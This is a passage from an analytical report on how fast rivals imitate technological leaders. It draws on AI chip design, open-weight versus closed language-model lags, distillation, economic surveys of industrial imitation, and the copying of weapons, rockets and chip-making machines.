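The weights a and b set how much crowding matters relative to wire length. A neural network uses the scores to learn which placements work well. Google's team first trains it on other chips so that it can apply some of what it learned to a new one.

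Google released much of its code in January 2022. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing parts and published their assessment in March 2023. They compared the system with simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and gradually accepts fewer of those that make it worse. Annealing scored better than Google's system on most of their tests, and a commercial layout program from Cadence generally did too. They also found that Google's code started from a rough layout made by a commercial program, which the *Nature* paper hadn't mentioned. Kahng later withdrew a 2021 commentary in *Nature* in which he had praised Google's work.

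Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had not trained the network on other chips first, a step central to the method. They also said the team had used about a twentieth as many machines to collect experience and half as many GPUs, stopped training too early and tested on chips of an older type. *Nature* had by then investigated the original paper and had not retracted it, but had published an addendum that explained more of the method.

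The lack of earlier training is a fair objection, since a rebuild that leaves out a central step can't show that the whole method fails. But in the instructions published with its code, Google had reported equally good results on one test chip without that step, so the San Diego team had some reason to leave it out. Google's strongest evidence comes from its own TPUs, and outsiders can't repeat those tests because the designs are secret. Google's continued use of AlphaChip suggests that its engineers find it helpful, but doesn't show that it works better than a good commercial program.

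The dispute also affects whether AlphaChip counts as unmatched since June 2021. If the San Diego results are right, rivals had nothing to catch up with, because annealing and commercial software could already do the job at least as well when Google published.

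## Measured gaps between language models

Language models provide the best evidence that followers can catch up quickly, because researchers can calculate dozens of lags for them, compared with only a handful for driverless taxis. The first careful study, of GPT-3, found lags of seven months to two years. By late 2026, lags were usually two to seven months.

### GPT-3 and its followers

Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities ends in late 2022, so it is now history. Its two main lags behind GPT-3 were 7 months for DeepMind's better model, Gopher, and 23 months for Meta's deliberate copy, OPT-175B. Cottier also estimated what the original and the copy had cost, with 90% intervals in brackets:

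| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

Meta's final training run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's, mainly because Nvidia had released a GPU that could do the training up to six times as efficiently. Followers who waited longer could save even more. In March 2022, too late to help Meta, DeepMind published a better way to divide computing between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Cottier calculates that a developer using this method could have equalled GPT-3 with about a third of the computing.

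Few organisations could follow, even at these prices. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind had come from a company with a machine-learning research business and more than $10 million, sometimes working with a university or a government. He concluded that the main barrier for most would-be followers was the cost of computing, followed by a shortage of experienced engineers.

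Money and experience can partly replace each other. In Cottier's model, the total cost of computing is:

cost = Q × P × D × K / U

The final training run for a copy of GPT-3 would cost about $820,000 on rented Nvidia A100 chips running at their full theoretical speed. A top laboratory with its own hardware might pay 30% of the rental price, reach 50% of full speed, and use twice as much computing in total as the final run needs. It would pay about $1 million in all. Four people with a couple of years' experience, renting their chips and making more mistakes, might pay 63% of the rental price, reach 30% of full speed, and use five times as much computing as the final run needs. They would pay about $8.6 million for the same model.

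Google and DeepMind could afford all this. They mainly lacked the conviction that scaling, or training ever larger models with more computing, would work. DeepMind was closer to that view. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher there, told Cottier that the company had begun to scale up its language models soon after he joined in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google had focused less on scaling and took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3, with PaLM, eleven months longer than DeepMind took. Both laboratories were rich, so the difference can't be due to the cost of computing.

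EleutherAI had the conviction to try to match GPT-3 but lacked the money. According to *EleutherAI* (2022), the group's own account, its GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest publicly available English language model when it came out in February 2022. It had 20 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. The group stopped at that size partly by choice, and it depended on free GPUs from CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company. Sid Black, who did most of the work on the model, put the chance that the group could have copied GPT-3 with more GPUs at 40–50%. EleutherAI is therefore a poor example of a follower that tried as hard as it could and failed.

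People who wanted to download a model of this quality waited the longest. Researchers had to apply for access to OPT-175B. In mid-November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3's publication, Cottier was 90% confident that there was no clearly better model that anyone could download immediately.

### How researchers measure the gap now

To measure how far one language model trails another, researchers now usually combine each model's results on many tests into a single score, find when a leading model first reached the follower's current score, and count the time since then. The leading models are normally closed, meaning outsiders can use them only through the developer's service.

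*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. The first closed model to reach that level, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had come out 64 days earlier, which was Kimi's lag at release. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best closed model at that point, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

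The lag of open-weight models grows by a day every day until a better one comes out. Suppose that open-weight developers release a better model every 90 days and are always 60 days behind when they do. The lag then climbs from 60 days to 150 before falling back. Measuring only on release days gives a lag of 60 days, but the average over all days is 105.

The measured gap also depends on what counts as catching up. Using its Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of random samples. According to *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, the average lag rises to six months if the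 open-weight model's best-estimate score must be higher.

A lag in months can also be converted into a difference in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete half of the time. Mozilla put the open-weight lag at 4.4 months. For closed models, the length of these tasks was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long:

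2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

For open-weight models, the length was doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, the gap would disappear in about 11 months.

It would be unwise to rely on a single index to predict when rivals will catch up. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index from the same company. Dborin hadn't taken the forecast seriously. He had repeated the calculation for 18 measures and found that the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months.

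### The gap in late 2026

Raschka's release-day figures vary considerably by model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies the same method to the 23 open-weight models that had set a new record by June 2026. Their lags ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months, and the longest was DeepSeek V3's in December 2024.

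The open-weight lag can differ from China's lag behind the United States, though people often use one to measure the other because the best open-weight models are now Chinese. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October, before it released the weights. Measured to that October launch, a Chinese company was only one to two months behind Claude Fable 5.1. Some Chinese companies, including Alibaba since 2024, also keep their best models closed, so a comparison of open-weight models leaves those out.

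Government testers have made their own comparisons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, is part of the US government, and the AI Security Institute, or AISI, is its British counterpart. Both tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 and which was probably the strongest open-weight model at the time. The results show how much the lag of a single model depends on the test:

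| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at a similar level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | 3.4 |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 (Dec 2025) | about 6 |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | about 4 |
| AISI, short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | about 4 |
| AISI, long attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | about 7 |

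The last two rows come from the same institute and cover the same subject. GLM-5.2 was three months further behind on a long attack than on a short, narrow task.

Cybersecurity lags seem to be somewhat longer than general ones. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, with the closed models on an Epoch AI index of cybersecurity skills and found a lag of 6 to 7 months. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi's weights were released about five months after Mythos 5, a slightly shorter lag. Neither model completed the hardest network AISI tried.

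A steady lag can still bring new dangers, because the followers' abilities rise along with the leaders'. In a test described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes for Firefox that hadn't yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The same page lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, another skill besides cybersecurity on which open-weight models do worse than their general scores suggest.

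Rich American laboratories can catch up with one another faster. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 23 October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, less than eight weeks after Fable's release. They also wrote that Google hadn't been this close to the frontier since February. Even a company with Google's resources can be further behind for most of a year than the shortest lags suggest.

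Most of these lags measure steady improvement. A new model usually scores a little higher than the last, and a follower can reach the same score by doing more of what everyone already does. GPT-3 was an exception, and Cottier estimates that it arrived about 11 months earlier than experts would have expected. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, draws a similar contrast between two Chinese models. He describes Kimi K3 as the result of scaling known methods well, and DeepSeek-R1 as a very quick change of direction after OpenAI introduced reasoning models. R1 is therefore the more useful case for judging how fast rivals copy a breakthrough.

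### Catching up with a tenth of the computing

Chinese developers have kept these lags short with much less computing than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind the GLM models) combined. In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether a company with a tenth of the leader's computing could make up for it by inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods or using the leader's models. Each of these can make training more efficient, but it offsets the shortfall only if it helps the poorer company more than the leader.

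Inventing is the only one of the three that could take a follower past the leader, but Epoch expects the richer companies to invent faster, if anything. Researchers need computing to find out whether an idea works on a large model, and leading laboratories use most of their computing for experiments. Richer companies can also hire more of the best people. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The main inventions behind modern language models, including reasoning, came from OpenAI and Google. Smaller laboratories do have some advantages, since a shortage of computing forces engineers to economise and a small laboratory loses less when a risky experiment fails. DeepSeek has invented several efficient techniques.

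Reasoning models are the clearest example of copying that worked well. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released R1, with its weights, on 20 January 2025, 130 days later, which matches the lag in Raschka's index. Epoch estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, and its guess for o1, which it calls speculative, is ten times as many. If that is about right, DeepSeek roughly matched o1 with a tenth of the computing. Epoch's other example of copying is the partial rebuild of AlphaFold 2, which took seven months.

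Reasoning was an unusually favourable case, however, because it improved models' efficiency much more than most new ideas do. A company that adopted it early could therefore make up for a large shortage of computing power. Copying a method also takes more than knowing what it is. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they probably wouldn't do if they could simply take over the leaders' methods. The leaders also copy, especially from followers that publish their methods and weights. Epoch doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power.

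The third way is distillation, for which the follower collects a leader's answers to a very large number of questions. DeepSeek showed how effective this can be by training several smaller models, from Alibaba's Qwen family, on R1's output. Epoch compares their scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for school students, on MATH, a set of easier contest problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

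| Model | Parameters in use at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's ability on MATH but little of it on the four-choice science questions, where guessing would score 25%. Testing it only on MATH would make it seem that distillation had nearly closed the gap.

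DeepSeek needed about 800,000 examples to distill its model into the Qwen models. At around 5,000 tokens each, that is 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and alleges that MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, that would be 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as many as DeepSeek used.

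How much computing distillation saves is uncertain. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the reasons. Epoch treats OpenAI's smaller models as distilled from the company's larger ones, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. The mini models do worse, though, on tests that need a lot of factual knowledge.

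Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation lets a follower get close to the leader's general ability with several times less computing, but not ten times less. If it made training four times as efficient, for example, a tenfold disadvantage in computing would shrink to two and a half times. Distillation also requires access to the leader's model, and a leader can keep its best models to itself or sell them only to chosen customers. Even with access, the follower probably has to run its own reinforcement learning, in which the model improves through trial and error, to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

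Epoch concluded that companies with a tenth of the computing power probably can't compete at the front, and that the Chinese lag was unlikely to shrink much in the next two or three years. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, while American companies are building enormous data centres. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag is some evidence that the gap is shrinking, but it is one release on one index. Epoch's estimate of the lag for open-weight models hardly changed, from three months in October 2025 to four months in May 2026. The analysis suggests that Chinese companies are more likely to stay a few months behind than to catch up soon.

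### What the scores leave out

These lags start when a leader releases a model, although the leader may have had it for months. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before publication, and that DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020. That would put the two about 14 months apart, twice the usual figure.

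Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or by training it on similar material. Followers have a strong reason to do so, because they use high scores to show that they have caught up. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public tests with results on eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Tuning is the obvious explanation for the extra four months, but that figure is probably an upper estimate of its effect, because the private tests may measure skills at which open-weight models are worse.

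Long comparisons are also difficult because old tests become too easy. Once every model scores nearly 100% on a test, it can't separate leaders from followers. SemiAnalysis, a research company, therefore divides the history of open-weight models into eras. For Meta's Llama 2 of 2023, the first open-weight model to approach the frontier, it uses four tests that helped define the frontier at that time. This is fairer to each model, but the lags for 2023 and 2026 are then based on tests of different abilities.

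The most serious gap in the evidence concerns how well models do real work. In October 2026 Epoch gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks from its own operations, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart concluded that the models could "not yet" do Epoch's jobs.

A follower could equal a leader's index score and still do this kind of work much worse, and the look-back method would count the leader as matched. None of the lags above is based on such tasks, so they don't show whether open-weight models are three months behind on real work or much further behind.

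## Surveys and histories of imitation in industry and arms

Competitors usually trail the best language models by two to seven months, which would be very quick in most other industries. When economists surveyed American companies in the 1980s, managers typically thought duplicating a competitor's major innovation would take one to three years. Weapons and other complicated machines have sometimes taken ten years or more to copy, even when the copier was rich and had stolen some of the plans.

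### Knowing and imitating

For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the American economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms on how quickly companies find out about their rivals' work. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked.

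A rival with this knowledge could not necessarily sell an equivalent product. Mansfield had studied that step in 1981 with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner. As he explains in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they gathered figures on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the north-eastern United States. Imitation costs included everything from research to factory equipment and the start of marketing, and imitation time ran from the start of the imitator's own research to its product launch. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long.

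Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, the imitator's cost was either below 40% or above 90% of the innovator's. For one product in seven, imitating cost at least as much as inventing, even though the copies were no better. Often the innovator had more know-how, gained from years of work on related products and not disclosed in its patents. Fourteen of the 48 products had no imitator yet, so their figures are the innovators' own estimates.

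Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2004), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, combine Mansfield's two results and conclude that imitation comes some time after rivals have the knowledge they need. The delay depends heavily on when the imitator starts. Suppose a leader takes four years from its first research to a launch, and an imitator needs 70% as long, or 2.8 years. If the imitator waits until it knows exactly how the product works, a year after the launch, it will finish 3.8 years behind the leader. If it starts as soon as it hears of the leader's decision, 15 months into the leader's project, it will finish at 1.25 + 2.8 = 4.05 years, less than a month behind.

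The second result is too optimistic, because an imitator that starts early has no finished product to study and would probably take longer. But it shows how rivals can seem to copy a breakthrough almost at once if they had already been working on it for years, as Nvidia had with the V100.

### Managers' estimates

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked managers in about 130 lines of business how long it would take to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to significantly affect the market. The table gives the number of industries whose median answer for new products fell in each range.

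| Time needed | Major product, no patent | Major product, patented | Typical product, no patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 25 | 8 | 85 |
| 1 to 3 years | 89 | 64 | 39 |
| 3 to 5 years | 12 | 40 | 4 |
| More than 5 years | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Timely duplication not possible | 2 | 9 | 0 |

Managers in only 15 of the 129 industries (12%) thought duplicating a major unpatented product would take more than three years or couldn't be done in time at all. For patented products, the number was 57 (44%). The figures for unpatented products are probably the better comparison for AI, where leaders seem to rely more on secrecy and a head start. By that standard, RoseTTAFold was quick at 7 months behind AlphaFold 2, OpenFold was ordinary at 24 months, and Zoox was very slow at 59 months behind Waymo's public service.

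Amazon's first AI chip, at 43 months, also looks slow, but the managers were estimating only how long duplication would take, not how long a company might wait before starting. The survey reports the median answer for a typical case in each industry, so it gives little information about the slowest products. A few industries with a median of two years could still have had some innovations that nobody matched for ten.

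Even in ordinary industries, the managers typically thought that only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation, and six to ten a typical one. They rated independent research as the best way to learn about a competitor's new product, at 5.0 on a scale of 1 to 7. Taking the product apart scored 4.8, buying a licence 4.6, and talking to the innovator's employees 3.6. Followers therefore had to do a good deal of research themselves, even when they could buy the product they wanted to copy.

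Levin and colleagues found that guided missiles and several kinds of industrial machinery were very expensive to duplicate even though patents gave them little protection. They suggest that such products are so complex that reverse-engineering them is expensive in itself.

### Entering the market

*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) provides the longest historical record. Lieberman and Montgomery cite its finding that the average wait for a competitor fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 by 1967–86. Agarwal and Gort think the main cause was that knowledge and skills moved more easily between firms, which reduced the pioneer's cost advantage. Growing markets also helped. The sample has only 46 products over a century, so the average for any one period depends on a small number of cases, but a tenfold fall is too large to dismiss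 easily.

Agarwal and Gort's interval ends when competitors begin to enter the market, a much weaker test than equalling the leader. By that test, even driverless taxis had a fairly short interval. Cruise opened its service to the public 16 months after Waymo did, less than half the 3.4-year average, but never came near Waymo's later scale. Similarly, Amazon offered customers its own AI chip 22 months after Google first rented out TPUs, but needed years more to supply a leading AI laboratory on a large scale. Agarwal and Gort's figures are good evidence that pioneers now have a market to themselves for a much shorter time, but not that followers have become correspondingly faster at matching what the pioneers can do.

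### Complexity and the copying of weapons

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have become so complex since the late nineteenth century that countries now find them harder to copy, despite global trade, the internet and computer espionage.

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any component may interfere with others, and n components form n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Thus 300 components form about 45,000 pairs, and 300,000 form about 45 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers may have up to a million times as many possible conflicts to check. Software has also grown, from about 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 Phantom of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35.

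A country that wants to copy such an aircraft needs what the Gillis call absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, test sites, machine tools and experienced people needed to use foreign knowledge. In the early twentieth century, a good civilian industry supplied most of this. Rolls-Royce, a carmaker, was delivering reliable aircraft engines within a year of starting to make them. Making modern weapons takes equipment that no civilian company has. A spy ring told the Soviet Union how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to produce them.

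More of the knowledge is also tacit, which means people learn it by doing and can't fully write it down. It is spread across large teams too, so a spy or defector can pass on only a small part of it. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35.

Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to relearn how to make Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had left. This is strong evidence for the Gillis' view of tacit knowledge, since the United States had every legal right to the original documents.

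### German battleships and Chinese fighters

The Gillis test their argument on two countries that tried hard to catch up. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with steam turbines and a main armament made up only of big guns, which made all existing battleships obsolete. Germany had little more than ten years of experience building warships. The German navy had ignored early intelligence about the design, and the navy's chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed research on turbines.

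Germany still matched the Dreadnought within three to five years, by the Gillis' count. By 1910–11, even German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines. Six inches of Krupp's armour was about as strong as eight inches of a British maker's, and Krupp could use its knowledge of steel from civilian work. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, according to figures the Gillis cite. That suggests similar technology, though accuracy also depends on training and visibility.

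China had more help but made slower progress. The United States put the F-22, a stealth fighter, into service in 2005. Chinese hackers broke into American defence servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, and it learned from Russian, Israeli and Western companies. It put its own stealth fighter, the J-20, into service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22.

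Gilli and Gilli judged that the J-20 was still clearly worse. Radar could detect it more easily from the sides and rear, and its small front wings probably made it more visible from ahead. Its engines could not keep it above the speed of sound without afterburners, which burn a lot of extra fuel. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, yet one of the new engines exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later engineers reportedly still didn't know why.

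China took about twenty years to get the J-20 from the start of the project into service, and the United States took about as long with the F-22. China therefore saved hardly any time, whereas the imitators Mansfield studied took 30% less time on average. China may have saved some money, since the Gillis cite estimates of $100–120 million for each J-20 and $143 million for each F-22. They put the saving at 14 to 20%, but those prices give 16 to 30%. The price of one aircraft also leaves out most of the development cost, where an imitator should save the most.

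### The critics

Scholars who replied to the article included Michael Horowitz, whom the Gillis had quoted as an example of the view that specific technologies are not difficult to copy. Horowitz and Pasandideh (2019) published their response, *Correspondence*, in the same journal, and the Gillis answered them there.

Robert Farley, another specialist in military technology, questions the choice of cases. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), he argues that the Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies in a new way, whereas stealth required new research. Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun ship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. Farley thinks precision-guided weapons would be a better modern equivalent, because they also combine existing parts and China seems to have mastered them more fully than stealth. He adds that the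 Gillis leave out legal barriers, such as export controls.

The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that the Dreadnought was the most complex weapon of its time and used parts that were new or unfinished. The Royal Navy didn't choose its main fire-control system until 1913. They also argue that the F-22 was a new combination of improved parts. On radar, the F-117 looked no bigger than a golf ball, and the F-22 no bigger than a marble. In any case, they say, their theory is about how copying has changed over 150 years, and the growth in complexity matters more than differences between kinds of innovation.

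That answer makes the two cases more comparable, but two cases can't separate the effect of the period from the effect of the technology. If China did master guided weapons quickly, then some modern weapons are still fairly easy to copy, and complexity would explain the difference better than the period does. Export controls could also explain part of China's delay, but probably not all of it, because China had access to stolen designs and foreign advisers.

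Mauro Gilli told Franz-Stefan Gady of The Diplomat that the most common objection was that a country can copy anything if it wants to badly enough. He answered that China had been working on this type of jet engine since the 1980s. Published science hadn't been enough for rivals to copy stealth either. The Gillis point out in the second part of *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* that a Soviet physicist explained in a journal in 1962 how to reduce radar reflections, and that American professors had been publishing on stealth since the 1980s.

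China has since made a great deal of progress. *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters* (Balestrieri, 2026) compares China's fleet with the 187 F-22s that the United States built. An improved version, the J-20A, flew in a rehearsal for the Zhuhai air show on 4 December 2026, according to *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026). Chinese state television has also reported that the J-20's domestic engines let it sustain supersonic speeds, according to *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A* (Li, 2026). If that is true, China has overcome one of the main weaknesses that the Gillis described.

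Production numbers are a poor test of whether China has matched the F-22, because the United States stopped building it in 2011 and moved on to the F-35. State television is hardly a neutral source on the engines, and the two fighters have never met in combat. The Gillis' claim that China could not catch up quickly has held up well, since even its first stealth fighter took twelve years. But the weaknesses the Gillis found in 2019 were not permanent, and they never said that China was bound to fail.

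### Reusable rockets and chip-making machines

Two civilian technologies have kept their leaders ahead for about as long as the F-22. On 21 December 2015 SpaceX launched satellites into orbit with a Falcon 9 rocket and landed its booster, the large first stage, upright on the ground. In March 2017 it flew a used booster.

Rivals could watch the landing on video, but they still had to learn how to restart engines on a stage falling faster than sound, keep the stage steady and stop it at the right moment. Even at its lowest power, a single Falcon 9 engine produces more thrust than the nearly empty stage weighs, so the booster can't hover and must reach zero speed just as it touches down. SpaceX had crashed two boosters on a ship earlier in 2015 while learning to do this.

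Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, became the second company to land an orbital booster this way on 13 November 2025, 119 months after SpaceX. It already had the basic idea and the skill, having landed a smaller rocket that went to the edge of space and back a month before SpaceX's success. It then spent most of the next ten years developing a much larger rocket and its engines. In December 2025 two Chinese rockets, Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A, reached orbit but lost their boosters in landing attempts.

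Some rivals didn't try to reuse their boosters. The makers of Europe's Ariane 6 and the American Vulcan had already chosen designs with disposable boosters when SpaceX made its landing, and they doubted that they would launch often enough for reuse to pay. The ten-year lag is therefore partly a result of business decisions, as was the lag in matching Google's chips.

The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. These machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which air and glass absorb, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely smooth mirrors. A laser produces the light by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. ASML delivered its first test machines in 2006, and chipmakers were using its EUV machines for mass production by 2019.

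American and Japanese researchers had published much of the basic science. Japan's Nikon built a test machine but never turned it into a commercial product. ASML and its suppliers had to learn how to make the light bright enough, the mirrors accurate enough and the machine reliable enough to run day and night in a factory. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, so a rival has to match the skills of both ASML and its suppliers.

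Export controls stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to China, which gave China a strong reason to build one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype early that year, 19 years after ASML's first test machines. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Those dates would put China 9 to 11 years behind the start of mass production on ASML's machines. Hiring former ASML engineers evidently helped, but it didn't remove the need for years of testing.

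### How well the comparison fits AI

The surveys are a better guide than the histories to how common long lags are, because they don't single out famous slow cases. Levin and colleagues asked about ordinary innovations across most of American manufacturing and found that lags of more than three years were unusual without a patent.

But their answers are almost forty years old, and technical knowledge now spreads faster. Adams and colleagues studied how long American scientists took to cite one another's papers between 1981 and 1999. University citations peaked after about three and a half years on average, and computer science was the slowest field, at four and a quarter. Citing a paper isn't the same as using its method, but these lags are still much longer than RoseTTAFold's seven months. The 1980s surveys therefore probably overstate how long an AI company now needs to learn what a rival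 has done.

These studies may be less out of date on how long it takes to build and test something. Robotaxi companies and chip designers such as Graphcore had to make many parts work together, as builders of fighter aircraft do, and Waymo's followers took about as long to match it as the Gillis' work would suggest.

The Gillis' argument fits language models much less well. The Gillis expected weapons to become even harder to imitate as they gained autonomy and software. Measured by number of parts, a language model with hundreds of billions of weights is far more complex than any fighter, yet rivals usually match one within months. A training program sets all the weights automatically, so a follower needs a good procedure, data and enough computing, and can end up with completely different weights that work just as well. The follower can also use distillation, which has no equivalent for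 a stealth fighter.

For language models, recent direct measurements are therefore a much better guide than the history of battleships or jet engines. The older cases become more relevant when a language model is one part of a larger system, such as a robot or a weapon, that has to work reliably in the physical world.

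## Which features slowed imitation

Some of Waymo's rivals took about five years to follow its public service, while OpenAI's rivals took about four months to follow o1, although rich companies had seen the original in both cases. Economists and sociologists have proposed at least five explanations for such differences. These explanations lead to different predictions about which followers will be slow, so the AI cases can help test them.

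### Unclear causes and unwritten skills

A successful company may not know exactly why it succeeds. In *Uncertain Imitability*, Lippman and Rumelt (1982) built an economic model on this idea, called causal ambiguity, which they described as a "basic ambiguity concerning the nature of the causal connections between actions and results" (quoted in Reed and DeFillippi, *Causal ambiguity*). In the model, companies enter an industry one after another without knowing how efficient they will be. Some stay more profitable than others, even though none has market power or benefits from being large.

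The model can also explain why nobody enters a profitable industry. Suppose entry costs $10 million, and one entrant in five finds a good process and earns $40 million, while the rest earn nothing. Entrants earn $8 million on average, less than the cost of entry, so outsiders stay away and the one efficient company keeps its $40 million. The theory therefore predicts that followers who copy everything they can see will get very different results from one another, and that many won't try.

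The sociologist Harry Collins found that nobody he spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 but kept it secret until early 1970. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed the seven British laboratories that had built or were building one in the summer of 1971. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anybody who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. The successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one.

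Imitation was slow partly because the laboratories with working lasers didn't know which details mattered. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossible and lost perhaps six months. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. A group that built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser couldn't get it to run and gave up. There was also some deliberate secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

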